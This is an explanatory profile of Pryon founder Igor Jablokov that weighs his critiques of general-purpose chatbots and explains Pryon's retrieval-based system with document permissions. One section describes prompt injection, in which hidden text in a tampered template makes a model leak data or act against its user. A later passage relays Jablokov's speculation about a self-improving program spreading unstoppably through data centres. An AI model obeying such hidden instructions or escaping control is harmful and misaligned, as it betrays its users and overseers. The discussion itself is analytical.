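# Igor Jablokov and Pryon's case for accurate, attributable and secure enterprise AI

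## Who Igor Jablokov is and what Pryon sells

Igor Jablokov is a Greek-born computer engineer and entrepreneur. In 2017 he founded Pryon, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that sells artificial intelligence to large companies and government agencies. He ran it for more than six years and now chairs it.

In interviews and talks, Jablokov argues that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are unfit for high-stakes work because they invent answers, expose private data and hide their sources. He wants companies and governments to use systems that answer only from documents they have approved, cite the source of each answer and enforce each user's access permissions. Pryon sells such a system, so his career and backers are relevant to how much to trust his claims.

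### IBM, Yap and Alexa

Jablokov spent his first six years on the island of Poros, without electricity or running water, according to Brown's *Driven to Innovate*, an alumni feature from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The family then moved to Philadelphia. He studied computer engineering at Penn State and joined IBM in Charlotte in 1996. He said on Triangle Tweener Talks, a podcast about Raleigh-area start-ups, that he took over a small AI group at IBM in 2002 after emailing the group so often that its members offered him the job to make him stop.

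The group worked on "multimodal" computing, meaning programs that accept and produce speech as well as text. It built web browsers that users could talk to before smartphones existed. It also tested early assistants in a Miami children's hospital, on a university campus and at Disney's Epcot. The software used statistical methods to estimate which words a speaker had said, partly from how often sequences of two, three or four words occur.

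Jablokov calls this work "the baby version of Watson", the IBM question-answering system that later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His biographies go further and credit him with leading the team that designed Watson's precursor. Almost the same sentence appears in NACD's *Igor Jablokov*, a profile from an association of company directors, in UNC Charlotte's *Igor Jablokov*, and in the introduction to an interview by Pierce (2024) in *Founders Forum*, so the three don't count as separate confirmations. Brown says only that Jablokov worked with the group whose project eventually became Watson.

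Jablokov left IBM because it was losing interest in the field, and in 2006 he started Yap with his brother Victor. Yap turned speech into text on remote servers, and much of its business was transcribing voicemail. Jablokov says phone companies bought the transcripts once they noticed that customers who had them were half as likely to leave. He says Yap had almost 50 million users and raised about $12 million.

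The sale to Amazon has independent support. Boulton (2011), in *Amazon Buys Yap, Joining Apple, Google in Speech Recognition*, traced it through a legal filing. Dion Acquisition Sub, whose address was an Amazon building in Seattle, bought Yap on 8 September 2011.

Amazon's use of Yap after the sale is harder to establish. Jablokov says that Yap became Alexa, the voice assistant that Amazon released in 2014 with its Echo speaker. *Amazon Part 2*, a Bloomberg podcast episode on Alexa's origins, gives this some support. It recounts how Amazon offered to buy a company of Boston-based AI scientists in 2011, while Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was leading a secret team to build the Echo. Bloomberg's summary doesn't name the company, but most of Yap's researchers worked around Boston and the year matches. So Amazon probably did buy Yap with the Echo in mind. It is less clear whether Yap was "the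 foundation" of Alexa, as Jablokov's biographies say. He left soon after the sale, three years before Alexa's release, and only Amazon could say how much of Yap's technology was still in it by then.

The Siri claim is weaker. Jablokov says that Yap was "secretly working with Apple on Siri before the iPhone even came out", which would mean before mid-2007. Siri came from a separate start-up, which Apple bought in 2010. Yap hired from Apple's iPod team and may well have done speech work for Apple, but the only evidence for the Siri claim is Jablokov's word.

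When it announced its largest funding round, Pryon (2023) promoted its founders as "the minds behind" Alexa, Siri and Watson. The phrase may cover others besides Jablokov, since Pryon's chief technology officer, David Nahamoo, spent 36 years as a scientist at IBM.

### Answering from memory and answering from a document

Jablokov says the idea for Pryon came from a dream in which he sat in his office talking to Alexa, Siri, Microsoft's Cortana and Watson, and they all answered at once. He woke up with a design for making such systems work together and tried to give it away to friends at Amazon and IBM. He founded a company only after a friend at Cisco offered to buy the idea. In 2023, in Leaders' *An AI Knowledge Platform*, he described Pryon's purpose as giving people inside companies and governments the instant answers that consumers could already get by asking a device.

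The difficulty lies in how a chatbot produces its answers. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers until the predictions are good, but it does not give the model a set of documents to look things up in. When a user asks a question, the model writes a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. The reply is often true because the training text contained the fact many times. When the model has little relevant training text to draw on, it can still produce what engineers call a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented fluently as fact.

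Suppose an employee asks a model how many weeks of parental leave her company gives. The policy is on an internal server and was not in the model's training data. Without it, the model can draw only on other companies' policies, and it may answer "twelve weeks" because that is a common figure, when her company gives sixteen. A well-behaved model might reply that it doesn't have the answer, but if it guesses, the wording won't show that it is guessing. If the model is given the policy before the question, it only has to read the figure from the text, and it can point the employee to the paragraph.

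Tying an answer to particular documents in this way is called grounding. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates it, so users don't have to paste in the right policy by hand. A search program finds the relevant passages in a set of documents, and the model then writes an answer from them. The search may return the wrong document, such as last year's policy or the one for the Canadian office, and the model may misread a passage even when the search finds the right one.

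When Scot Wingo, the host of Triangle Tweener Talks, said that grounded systems can still hallucinate, Jablokov agreed. Pryon's marketing is less careful. When the company announced a new head of product, it promised customers AI "without the existential risks of hallucinations" (Pryon, 2025).

In early 2025 Jablokov told the journalist Ian Krietzberg, in The Deep View's *The five taboos that Silicon Valley broke* (2025), that "we practically invented" RAG. He also said that Pryon uses the LLM only to handle language, while the substance comes from the customer's own knowledge. The evidence for the first claim is the recollection of a friend, Robbie Allen, another North Carolina entrepreneur. Allen told the regional magazine Business North Carolina that the idea of RAG dates from 2020 and that he remembers Jablokov describing the basic concept when he first talked about questioning company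 databases in ordinary language. That is decent evidence that Jablokov saw early on how RAG could be used, but it is not enough to show that he invented it.

### What Pryon sells and who paid for it

Pryon called its product a "knowledge operating system" in 2023. Since 2025 it has called it a "memory layer", a store of company knowledge that other AI programs can query. The core product has changed less than its name. The software reads a customer's files, including scans, recordings and video, answers questions asked in ordinary language, and cites the source. An answer can be extractive, meaning a passage quoted word for word, or a summary that a model writes using RAG. Customers can run the software in the cloud, on their own machines, or air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks.

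Pryon lists its customers by sector: energy, finance, government, healthcare, industry, materials, technology and utilities. Brown names a few, including Dell, Nvidia, Westinghouse and a unit of the World Economic Forum. Most of the uses are routine, such as customer support, internal help desks, maintaining industrial equipment, and helping sales engineers answer questions about complicated products. The company is small for the claims it makes, with about 100 employees in early 2025, fewer than ten of them in Raleigh, according to Business North Carolina. It keeps its finances private.

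Pryon was funded by venture capital. VentureBeat reported that it raised a $4.5 million seed round in November 2018 and a $20 million Series A in 2019. The Series A investors included the Rise of the Rest Seed Fund, which is part of AOL co-founder Steve Case's investment firm, Revolution. In 2021 Pryon announced another round, which brought in former IBM chief executive Samuel Palmisano and the company that manages Duke University's investments.

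Pryon raised $100 million in its Series B on 19 September 2023, much more than it had raised before. The round was led by investor Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund, which Jablokov describes as "dual use", meaning that it backs technology with both civilian and military applications. Tull justified the investment by saying that the United States needed trustworthy computing to stay ahead in AI. In early 2025, Wingo put Pryon's total funding at more than $160 million.

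### JD Vance as investor and director

JD Vance, who has since become vice president of the United States, was an early backer of Pryon. Jablokov told Krietzberg that Vance, then known mainly for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, phoned him unexpectedly, mentioned having worked with the investor Peter Thiel, and offered to become Pryon's biggest investor, join its board and help run the company. In Jablokov's paraphrase, which suits his own argument, Vance expected Pryon to build AI differently from the West Coast firms and thought that somebody had to export values along with technology.

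Revolution (2024) confirmed, in the week Donald Trump picked Vance as his running mate, that Vance had led its investment in Pryon. Business North Carolina attributes the deal to Mithril Capital, Thiel's firm, but this looks like a mistake. McKenna (2024) reports in *Venture capitalists get one of their own with Trump’s VP pick* that Vance moved from Mithril to Revolution in 2017, two years before the Series A, and Jablokov told Wingo that Vance was working with Case at the time. Pryon's blog article *When my appearance starts looking rougher* (2019) also lists Vance among the investors in the $20 million round.

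Vance's seat on Pryon's board is harder to confirm. Business North Carolina says he held it for two years before his election to the Senate in 2022. But Axios' *J.D. Vance's short career in venture capital* (2024) reported that his only board seat was at AppHarvest, an indoor-farming company in Kentucky. McKenna repeats this but credits Axios, so it is not independent confirmation. Revolution's statement does not mention a board seat. Zonebourse's *J. D. Vance*, an entry on a financial data site, lists him as a current Pryon director, but it also lists his post at Narya, a fund he left in 2022, as current. An observer's seat, which lets an investor attend meetings without a vote, would reconcile the accounts, but none of them mentions one. For now the directorship is Jablokov's claim, and the one news organisation that looked into Vance's board seats contradicts it.

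Vice President Vance may still have a small indirect stake in Pryon, which sells to the government. Sludge's *Vance Owns Investments in Companies Receiving Defense Contracts* (2025) reports that his 2025 financial disclosure lists up to $250,000 in the Rise of the Rest Seed Fund. Pryon named that fund among the investors in its 2023 round, though the fund may have sold its shares since. Vance's holding in the fund is trivial compared with Pryon's funding and is not evidence of favours.

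### From chief executive to chairman

Jablokov no longer runs Pryon. At the Series B he was chief executive and Chris Mahl, a software executive who had joined in 2021, was president and chief operating officer. Pierce introduced Jablokov as chief executive on 9 January 2024. By 3 January 2025 NACD listed him as founder and chairman, and within weeks Business North Carolina was describing Mahl as chief executive. The change therefore almost certainly happened during 2024. Pryon does not appear to have announced it, which may be why so many pages disagree. Aspen Security Forum's *Igor Jablokov* lists him as chairman, but another of the forum's pages lists him as chief executive. A UNC Charlotte page gives both titles. Krietzberg introduced him as chief executive in an episode recorded on 14 February 2025, but its show notes list him as chairman.

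Jablokov made the case against chatbots mostly in interviews between 2023 and early 2025, and web and news searches turned up no statement of his from 2026. Later company statements are mostly Mahl's. According to Pryon's *Chris Mahl*, Mahl's career has been in sales and operations, at companies including Salesforce and Informatica. Jablokov credits him with changing Pryon from a company driven by research and product to one driven by clients. In October 2025 Mahl called the memory layer "the most critical infrastructure investment enterprises and governments will make" in the next decade.

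Jablokov and Mahl both gain if buyers believe them. Jablokov founded Pryon and chairs its board, and Mahl's job is to sell its products. Some of the favorable sources also have a stake. Wingo, who gave Jablokov his longest and warmest interview and praised him again in Business North Carolina, leads the Triangle Tweener Fund, an early investor in Pryon.

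## What Jablokov objects to in general-purpose chatbots

Jablokov objects to how companies built chatbots as much as to what chatbots do. In February 2025 he told Krietzberg that AI had seemed to speed up because the industry broke "five taboos", practices that he and his colleagues had avoided on ethical grounds:

1. turning a non-profit into a business
2. copying the web without regard to copyright
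3. releasing systems that produce false statements
4. letting people read users' private queries
5. encouraging users to treat a chatbot as all-knowing, or as a therapist

Jablokov had already drawn up a longer list of risks for business buyers. In SiliconANGLE's *The historical roots, present challenges and future possibilities of AI* (2023), he spoke of "about 17 different risks" in adopting LLMs. KMWorld's *How Pryon mitigates the risks of GenAI in enterprise contexts*, an article about a Pryon webinar, listed 18. Most of these concern accuracy, confidentiality, attacks or legal issues.

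| Group | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, static training data, problems "memorialized in code", toxic and biased responses, model collapse, model drift |
| Confidentiality | Data leakage, lack of user access control |
| Attack | Prompt injection, reverse engineering, supply chain attacks, adversarial attacks, poisoned training data |
| Law | Copyright, other legal constraints |
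| Cost and design | Vendor lock-in, energy consumption, the limits of relying on one large model |

This is a vendor's list, and some of it (vendor lock-in, for instance) applies to almost any business software, Pryon's included.

### Creative and critical uses

Jablokov sees value in some uses of generative AI. At the webinar he called it "transformative in certain public, imaginative, and creative use cases". But an invented detail that is harmless in a short story could do great harm in the instructions for restarting a turbine. He told Krietzberg that somebody had to do "the adulting of AI" for power plants, hospitals, water treatment plants and airports.

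The distinction is sensible, but it leaves out much of what people use chatbots for. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, accepts that unpredictable output may have creative value, but adds that people also use chatbots as personal organisers, health guides and learning partners, where they expect reliable answers. Much of Pryon's own business also falls between the two categories, since a help desk is neither creative nor critical infrastructure. Most buyers would learn more by asking how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone would notice it.

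### False and outdated answers

Jablokov says computer engineers earned their living by producing predictable results, such as a light that goes on when someone presses a button. Chatbots don't produce predictable results, and he thinks OpenAI released them anyway because it was racing Google's DeepMind. He calls their false output "the alignment problem". Researchers usually use that phrase for the broader problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Misalignment can occur without false output, as when a model misleads people using only true statements, and even a well-aligned model can get a date wrong.

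Predictability is also an odd standard for a speech-recognition engineer to set, since the software Jablokov worked on at IBM produced estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 2023 he told Leaders that Pryon gave "greater than 90 percent accuracy on day one", which means nearly one answer in ten could be wrong.

Jablokov's objection is stronger if it is about errors that users can't see. A bad voicemail transcript usually looks garbled, so the reader knows to play the recording. A hallucination shows no such sign of error, and if the chatbot cites nothing, the reader has no source to check it against.

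Jablokov also lists static training data as an accuracy risk. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it may describe a safety procedure that the company has since replaced. He adds that models do not reliably "forget" wrong or outdated information. This is true of a model answering from memory, but it is less of a problem for current chatbots, which can search the web or read a file before they answer. They still have to find the right version of the information.

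### The chatbot as oracle and therapist

Jablokov considers the fifth taboo "the most nefarious one". AI companies say we are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people can. Some users then start to believe that a chatbot has divine insight, "like a burning bush". If companies also recommend chatbots for mental health support, he argues, a vulnerable person may take a harmful reply as authoritative. He said adults and teenagers had already killed themselves because of what chatbots told them.

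Families have made similar allegations in court. Four months before the interview, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility for his death. The danger is serious, but Jablokov's explanation doesn't fit the Florida case well. Character.AI lets users talk to fictional characters, and Garcia described emotional attachment in her suit more than faith in an all-knowing machine.

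In a 2025 Dartmouth trial of 210 adults, people who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy and supervised by researchers, had larger falls in symptoms of depression than people on a waiting list. This supports Jablokov's general preference for specialised systems, but it does not show that a general-purpose chatbot is a safe therapist.

### Who reads the chats

Jablokov says people assume that a search query passes through a mechanical process protected by encryption. He warns that with many LLMs, workers in "offshore contact centers" may be reading it. He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare several replies to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well.

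Jablokov conflates RLHF with the review of real chats by company staff. RLHF doesn't require anyone to read private chats, because raters can work from prompts written for the purpose. Companies separately have staff read samples of real chats to check quality or investigate abuse. The two practices can overlap. In the RLHF work OpenAI described in 2022, many of the prompts came from people trying out its models online, and OpenAI filtered the training prompts for personal details.

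Jablokov's warning is broadly right for consumer accounts. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all train on consumers' chats unless the user had switched this off. Google also told Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. All three companies said they did not train on business customers' data by default.

Pryon's *Three key takeaways*, a summary of a 2023 podcast with Jablokov, concedes that ChatGPT Enterprise promises not to train on company data, but argues that the model may already have learned other companies' secrets from earlier users. That is possible, but Pryon gives no example.

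Companies already used human reviewers before chatbots. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings from Alexa, which Jablokov says grew out of his own company.

He also says that lawyers everywhere are writing breach notices because employees have uploaded sensitive documents to chatbots. This is a separate problem, since the document has left the company whether or not anyone reads it. "Everywhere" is an exaggeration, but Samsung did restrict chatbot use in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT.

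Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), who interviewed 62 data and technology executives, also warn that users of public tools may accidentally disclose confidential data. According to MIT Sloan, they separate risks built into a model from risks that come from how people use it. Careless uploads are the second kind, and a company can reduce them by training its staff and giving them an approved business account, without buying anything from Pryon.

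Access control problems are harder to fix by training staff. Suppose a company trains a model on all its files, including the payroll. The model has no reliable record of who is allowed to know what, so anyone who asks the right question might learn a colleague's salary. Pryon describes the risk as "giving any employee access to all company information". This can happen only if the company has put its information into the model or given the model unrestricted access to it. A system that opens files when a user asks a question can first check what that user is allowed to see, as Pryon's product does.

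### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides text in a document or web page, and a model processes it as an instruction. MIT CISR gives the example of a hiring manager who uses a chatbot to write a job description and pastes in text from a template that an attacker has tampered with. The hidden instructions cause the model to leak information or act against the manager's wishes.

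The attack works because the model receives the manager's request and the template as one stream of text. Developers can train it to give more weight to the request, but it cannot reliably separate the two.

Jablokov is right to list this risk, but any product that feeds documents to an LLM has it, including one that uses RAG. Restricting the system to approved documents gives an attacker fewer ways in, though it doesn't help if the person approving a document misses the hidden text.

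### OpenAI's non-profit and the copied web

Jablokov's first two taboos are connected. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. He argues that this status attracted resources no commercial start-up could have obtained, because suppliers could write off the spare computing capacity they gave it. With more capacity than it needed, OpenAI processed text copied from the whole internet.

OpenAI's shift toward profit explains less than Jablokov suggests. The company set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year, three years before ChatGPT came out. Google and Meta, which were never charities, also trained models on the web. The shift may still have been wrong, and Jablokov approved of Elon Musk's attempt to reverse it. But his complaint is about one company's promises to its donors and the public, and has little bearing on whether a hospital should use a chatbot.

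The copyright charge applies to the whole industry. AI companies defend their copying as fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

In the interview, Jablokov cited a three-day-old ruling against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that made an AI search tool for lawyers. Thomson Reuters had sued Ross, whose contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train the tool. Each memo had a legal question and passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. The contractors based the questions on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. As Jablokov said, fair use did not protect Ross because it was building a replacement for Westlaw.

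An appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

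But Ross's tool was much more like Pryon's product than like ChatGPT. When a lawyer typed in a question, it returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. Ross even grew out of a student competition to find uses for IBM's Watson. The company lost because of what it had copied and why, and showing users the original text of the opinions was no defence.

The ruling's effect on chatbots is uncertain. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's AI was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the defendants in the big chatbot cases compete with the plaintiffs. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*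 that the decision is bad news for companies like OpenAI. On the other side of the dispute, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The decision also binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, while most of the large chatbot cases are in California and New York.

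In one of the California cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Because the parties settled, Alsup's finding on training was not fully tested on appeal.

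Jablokov is right that companies took work they had no right to take, and one of them has paid a large sum for it. But the courts have not ruled that all unlicensed training is illegal, if that is what he means.

Jablokov also makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on the courts. American AI companies accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. He says that companies that took everyone's writing under fair use "don't have a leg to stand on" when a rival takes their models' output. The companies can reply that DeepSeek broke their terms of service, but many websites also had terms against copying. Jablokov wants AI companies to pay creators whose work they use.

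### Who owns what a chatbot writes

Jablokov warned in *The man behind Alexa's voice* (Hoffman, 2023) that companies would have no copyright in what they made with generative AI, "and so they can't put it in production". When Hoffman asked whether a studio that filmed a script by ChatGPT would have no claim against pirated copies, Jablokov replied, "I'm not an attorney, but yes."

US law has since moved partly toward his position. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright covers AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive content, and that writing a prompt generally doesn't qualify. A person can still own the parts they wrote, their changes to the output, and a creative arrangement of it. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

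Jablokov's answer to Hoffman was too broad. A script that ChatGPT wrote from a single prompt would probably have no copyright protection, but a script that a writer had reworked would have some. The studio would also normally own the rights to its film's acting, photography and music.

His conclusion about "production" doesn't follow either. A company may publish text it doesn't own, but it can't stop others from copying it. That limit matters to a film studio or a publisher, but hardly to a company answering an employee's question about parental leave. A summary written by Pryon's software would also have the same legal status as one written by ChatGPT.

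Pryon raises the more practical worry that a chatbot may give a programmer code copied from GitHub, a site where developers share their work, and that the programmer's company may then build it into a product without knowing whose it is. Since 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI have offered to cover some business customers' legal costs in copyright claims. This moves part of the financial risk to the vendor, but it doesn't help the company find out where the code came from.

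### "The web as you and I know it ended in 2022"

Jablokov told Hoffman that until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, everything people found in a web search was the product of human creativity. He predicted that most of the web would be "AI-generated vomit" by 2030, and that training new models on it would give them "tumors and cancers". He compared this to mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

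Jablokov's warning is mostly about provenance, the record of where content came from and who made it. He exaggerates how clean the old web was, since it already held plenty of machine-translated pages and automated spam. But a reader in 2021 could usually assume that a person had written a fluent, detailed article. That assumption is no longer safe, and often nothing on the page shows whether a person wrote it.

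Later research gives some support to his prediction about training. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. The models lost rare material first, and later ones produced nonsense. Researchers call this model collapse, which Jablokov listed as a risk in 2023.

But the experiment mostly replaced human text with machine text at each step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when researchers kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it. Developers now generate training data on purpose, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

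Synthetic data does not ruin a model if the developer filters it and keeps enough human work alongside it. The developer then needs to know which text is human and which is synthetic, so Jablokov's point about provenance holds up well. The point also applies to his own customers, because employees now write many of their reports and manuals with chatbots.

### Regulation and long-run risk

According to the editor's note to the Leaders interview, Jablokov believes in slowing the deployment of AI until there are principles and protections, but his own answers don't go that far. He says that companies chasing market share have often ignored decades of work on ethical guidelines, and that without rules AI can expose intellectual property and spread misinformation. He wants the United States to balance innovation with safeguards for sensitive uses. Few people would dispute that goal, but they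 would probably disagree about which uses are sensitive.

He also doubts that regulation will restrain the largest companies. He told Hoffman that Meta, Google and others have good lobbyists and will secure enough room to operate. Big companies "actually like regulation" when it makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, he said, citing banks as an example. The concern is reasonable, because a fixed cost such as a compliance department is a greater burden on a small company. It also serves his interests as the founder of a small company. Rules that required named sources and strict access controls would favour Pryon.

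The Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation near Washington, says in a profile of Jablokov that he sits on North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the governor and state agencies. The institute describes his approach as keeping AI under human control and giving it more authority only as it proves itself.

Jablokov told Krietzberg that he expects AGI to come from "some lonely person in a little garage", and probably not from a trillion-dollar company. That person would make a very small program that trains itself and grows, like a single-celled organism. The program would spread through the world's data centres regardless of borders or encryption, he said, and "you're not going to be able to stop it".

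Jablokov bases his argument on analogies with biology. He says that life began small, and that animals that evolve in a desert learn to conserve water, while those in a rainforest can waste it. He compares large laboratories to the rainforest animals because they solve problems by buying more chips.

The evidence so far is against Jablokov's prediction. The most capable models have come from organisations with enormous amounts of computing, and many of the gains in efficiency have come from large research teams. A small program that learns to improve itself is possible, but Jablokov doesn't explain how it would get from a garage to taking over data centres. His prediction also fits badly with his modest views on regulation. If anyone with a computer could start something unstoppable, safeguards for hospitals and power plants would not prevent it.

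## The system he proposes: approved documents, named sources and user permissions

Pryon's software arrives as "an empty vessel", Jablokov told SiliconANGLE, and the customer fills it with documents, which stay outside the model. A company could instead train an LLM further on its own files, which Jablokov compared, in his conversation with Krietzberg, to turning cows into hamburgers. That training mixes the facts into the model's numerical weights, so the company can't easily correct, cite or restrict access to a single document. It can do all three if the documents are stored separately. For this reason, Jablokov's rule is to use the model for language and the documents for facts.

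He told SiliconANGLE that this design avoids hallucinations. That claim is too strong, as he later conceded to Wingo, because a model can introduce factual errors even when it only rewords a source. For example, it might shorten the instruction "the pump may restart after 30 minutes unless the alarm has sounded" by dropping the last clause, which would be a dangerous error.

### From files to an answer

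Pryon (2024) described most of the steps when it launched its retrieval engine, the part of the product that finds passages. The steps are easier to follow with an example, such as a technician asking how long a pump must cool before a restart.

The customer first chooses the content. Jablokov divides content into four kinds: public, published, proprietary and personal. For a hospital, these might be a government vaccine schedule, a medical journal it subscribes to, its own surgical protocols and a doctor's notes. Mahl told VentureBeat that Pryon answers only from "the canonical representation of truth", but few companies have one. If the collection contains two editions of a pump manual, someone has to remove the old one or mark it as out of date.

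The software then turns each file into text. It recognises the letters in scans, diagrams and handwritten notes, and puts the text in the order a person would read it, which matters on a page with two columns. It removes clutter and splits the rest into passages. A bad split can obscure information that was clear in the original document. If the row that gives the pump's cooling time is separated from its column heading, the software cannot determine whether 30 means minutes or degrees.

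The next step is to build the index. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, so that passages with similar meanings are close together. The technician's question gets coordinates too, and the software looks for passages nearby. It can therefore match "cool before a restart" to a manual that says "allow the unit to return to ambient temperature", although the two share almost no words.

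People phrase the same question in many ways, so the software also adds alternative wordings to the question. Mahl also described starting from a passage and "bouqueting out" the questions it could answer.

A search for the nearest passage always returns one, so if the collection has nothing on this pump, the result may describe another. Pryon therefore tries to detect questions that the collection doesn't cover, so that the software can decline to answer them. Making this check stricter reduces the risk of giving the technician the wrong pump's cooling time, but it also makes the software decline more questions that the documents do answer.

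Three more models find and rank the best passages. Pryon doesn't explain what each one does, but search systems commonly use a fast model to pick candidates and a slower, more accurate one to rank them. The technician then gets an answer with its source.

### Quoted answers and written answers

The answer can take two forms. *DoD Streamlines Information Delivery for Military and Civilians*, Pryon's case study of an unnamed organisation in the US Defense Department, describes a chatbot that offers both. It has an extractive mode, which shows the top two answers directly from the source documents, and a generative mode, in which a model writes a summary.

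An extractive answer can't contain an invented sentence, but it can still be wrong if the search returns a wrong or outdated passage, or cuts off the right one before it states an exception. However, the technician sees the manual's own words and can open the page to read the surrounding text.

A generated answer is often more useful because it can combine several passages and fit the question better. It also brings back the risk of hallucination, for instance when the model merges two procedures. Pryon now advertises sentence-level citations for its defence customers in *Mission Ready Agentic AI*. These make checking quicker, but someone still has to open the cited page, because a model can attach a genuine citation to a sentence that the page doesn't support.

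The Defense Department chatbot also works in 80 languages. If a user reads an English regulation in Korean, a machine has translated it, so even in extractive mode the answer doesn't reproduce the regulation word for word.

Pryon says customers can pair its retrieval engine with generative LLMs, which may include the public models behind the chatbots Jablokov criticises. In that case, Pryon's system would differ much less from those chatbots, because the same model would write the answers. If an outside company hosts the model, the retrieved passages leave the customer's network along with the question. Pryon's promise that its own models don't train on customers' data wouldn't bind that company, so the customer would have to rely on the company's own terms.

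It is also hard to reconcile with how Jablokov describes his firm. He told Krietzberg that Pryon belongs to the rarest type of AI company, one that builds everything itself. His better argument in the same interview was that an LLM is an aircraft engine, perhaps the best in the world, and that buyers need "the rest of the plane": the access controls, the connections to other software and the audit records. That argument still holds if another company supplies the LLM, since airlines routinely fly planes with engines from a separate supplier.

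### Did Pryon invent RAG?

Jablokov's remark that "we practically invented" RAG is hard to reconcile with the published record. Lewis, Perez, Piktus and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, posted in May 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, built a search model to find the relevant ones, and trained it together with a second model that wrote the answer.

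One of their tests supports Jablokov's principle rather well. They asked the system who held 82 political offices and similar posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70 percent of the 2016 holders correctly when using the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, and 68 percent of the 2018 holders when using the 2018 edition. When the edition and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12 percent or less. The researchers had changed the system's answers by swapping the documents, without any retraining.

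Lewis and colleagues also had predecessors. IBM's Watson searched documents for candidate answers in 2011. In 2017 researchers at Stanford and Facebook built a program that searched Wikipedia and marked the answer in the text, and Google researchers published a closely related method, REALM, a few months before the RAG paper. Pryon, founded in 2017 and staffed partly by IBM veterans, may well have been working on similar methods, which would fit Robbie Allen's recollection.

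But searching for passages was already an old technique by then. The 2020 paper's contribution was to combine the search with a model that writes, and writing seems to have been Pryon's weaker side. In Pryon's *Implementing Federal GenAI Solutions (Expert Q&A)*, the company's head of federal solutions admits that its generative technology "was not fully mature" during its first federal project, which seems to have begun in late 2023. A patent, paper or demonstration dated before May 2020 could still support the claim, but Jablokov didn't offer Krietzberg one.

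### How the permissions work

Most companies already keep a list, for each document, of the people or groups who may open it. Document-level access control applies the same list to answers. Call the whole collection D, and call the list attached to a document L(d). The documents that a user u may draw on are then

**A(u) = { d in D : u is on L(d) }**

and the software ranks passages from A(u) only. A document outside that set can't influence the answer, because neither the ranking models nor the LLM ever receives it.

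Jablokov told SiliconANGLE that Pryon keeps the customer's access controls on each document when it imports the files, and that the answer can also depend on where the user is. These controls work only if the customer's permission lists are accurate. If the software uses a copy of the lists, it must update the copy when somebody changes jobs. A search system also makes old permission mistakes easier to exploit. For example, a salary spreadsheet mistakenly shared with the whole company may go unnoticed for years, until someone asks the system what a colleague earns.

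Jablokov's example of a hard question is "how many ice cream cones did we sell when it was 73 degrees out?" He told Krietzberg that it leaves a lot open. The person asking might be the chief executive or a store manager, and "ice cream" might include sorbet. The period isn't specified, and the company may not have a licence for the weather data.

Suppose that the chain has three shops in one city, that the question is about last summer, and that "73 degrees" means the day's high. These figures are invented:

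| Shop | Ice cream cones sold on 73-degree days | Sorbet cones sold on 73-degree days |
|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 60 |
| Harbour | 320 | 40 |
| Station | 580 | 100 |
| All shops | 1,300 | 200 |

The chief executive is allowed to open all three shops' records, so the answer is 1,300 cones, or 1,500 with sorbet. The Harbour shop's manager is allowed to open only that shop's records and gets 320, or 360 with sorbet. Both answers are correct. A good system would also show the manager that the figure covers only one shop, since "we" could have meant the chain.

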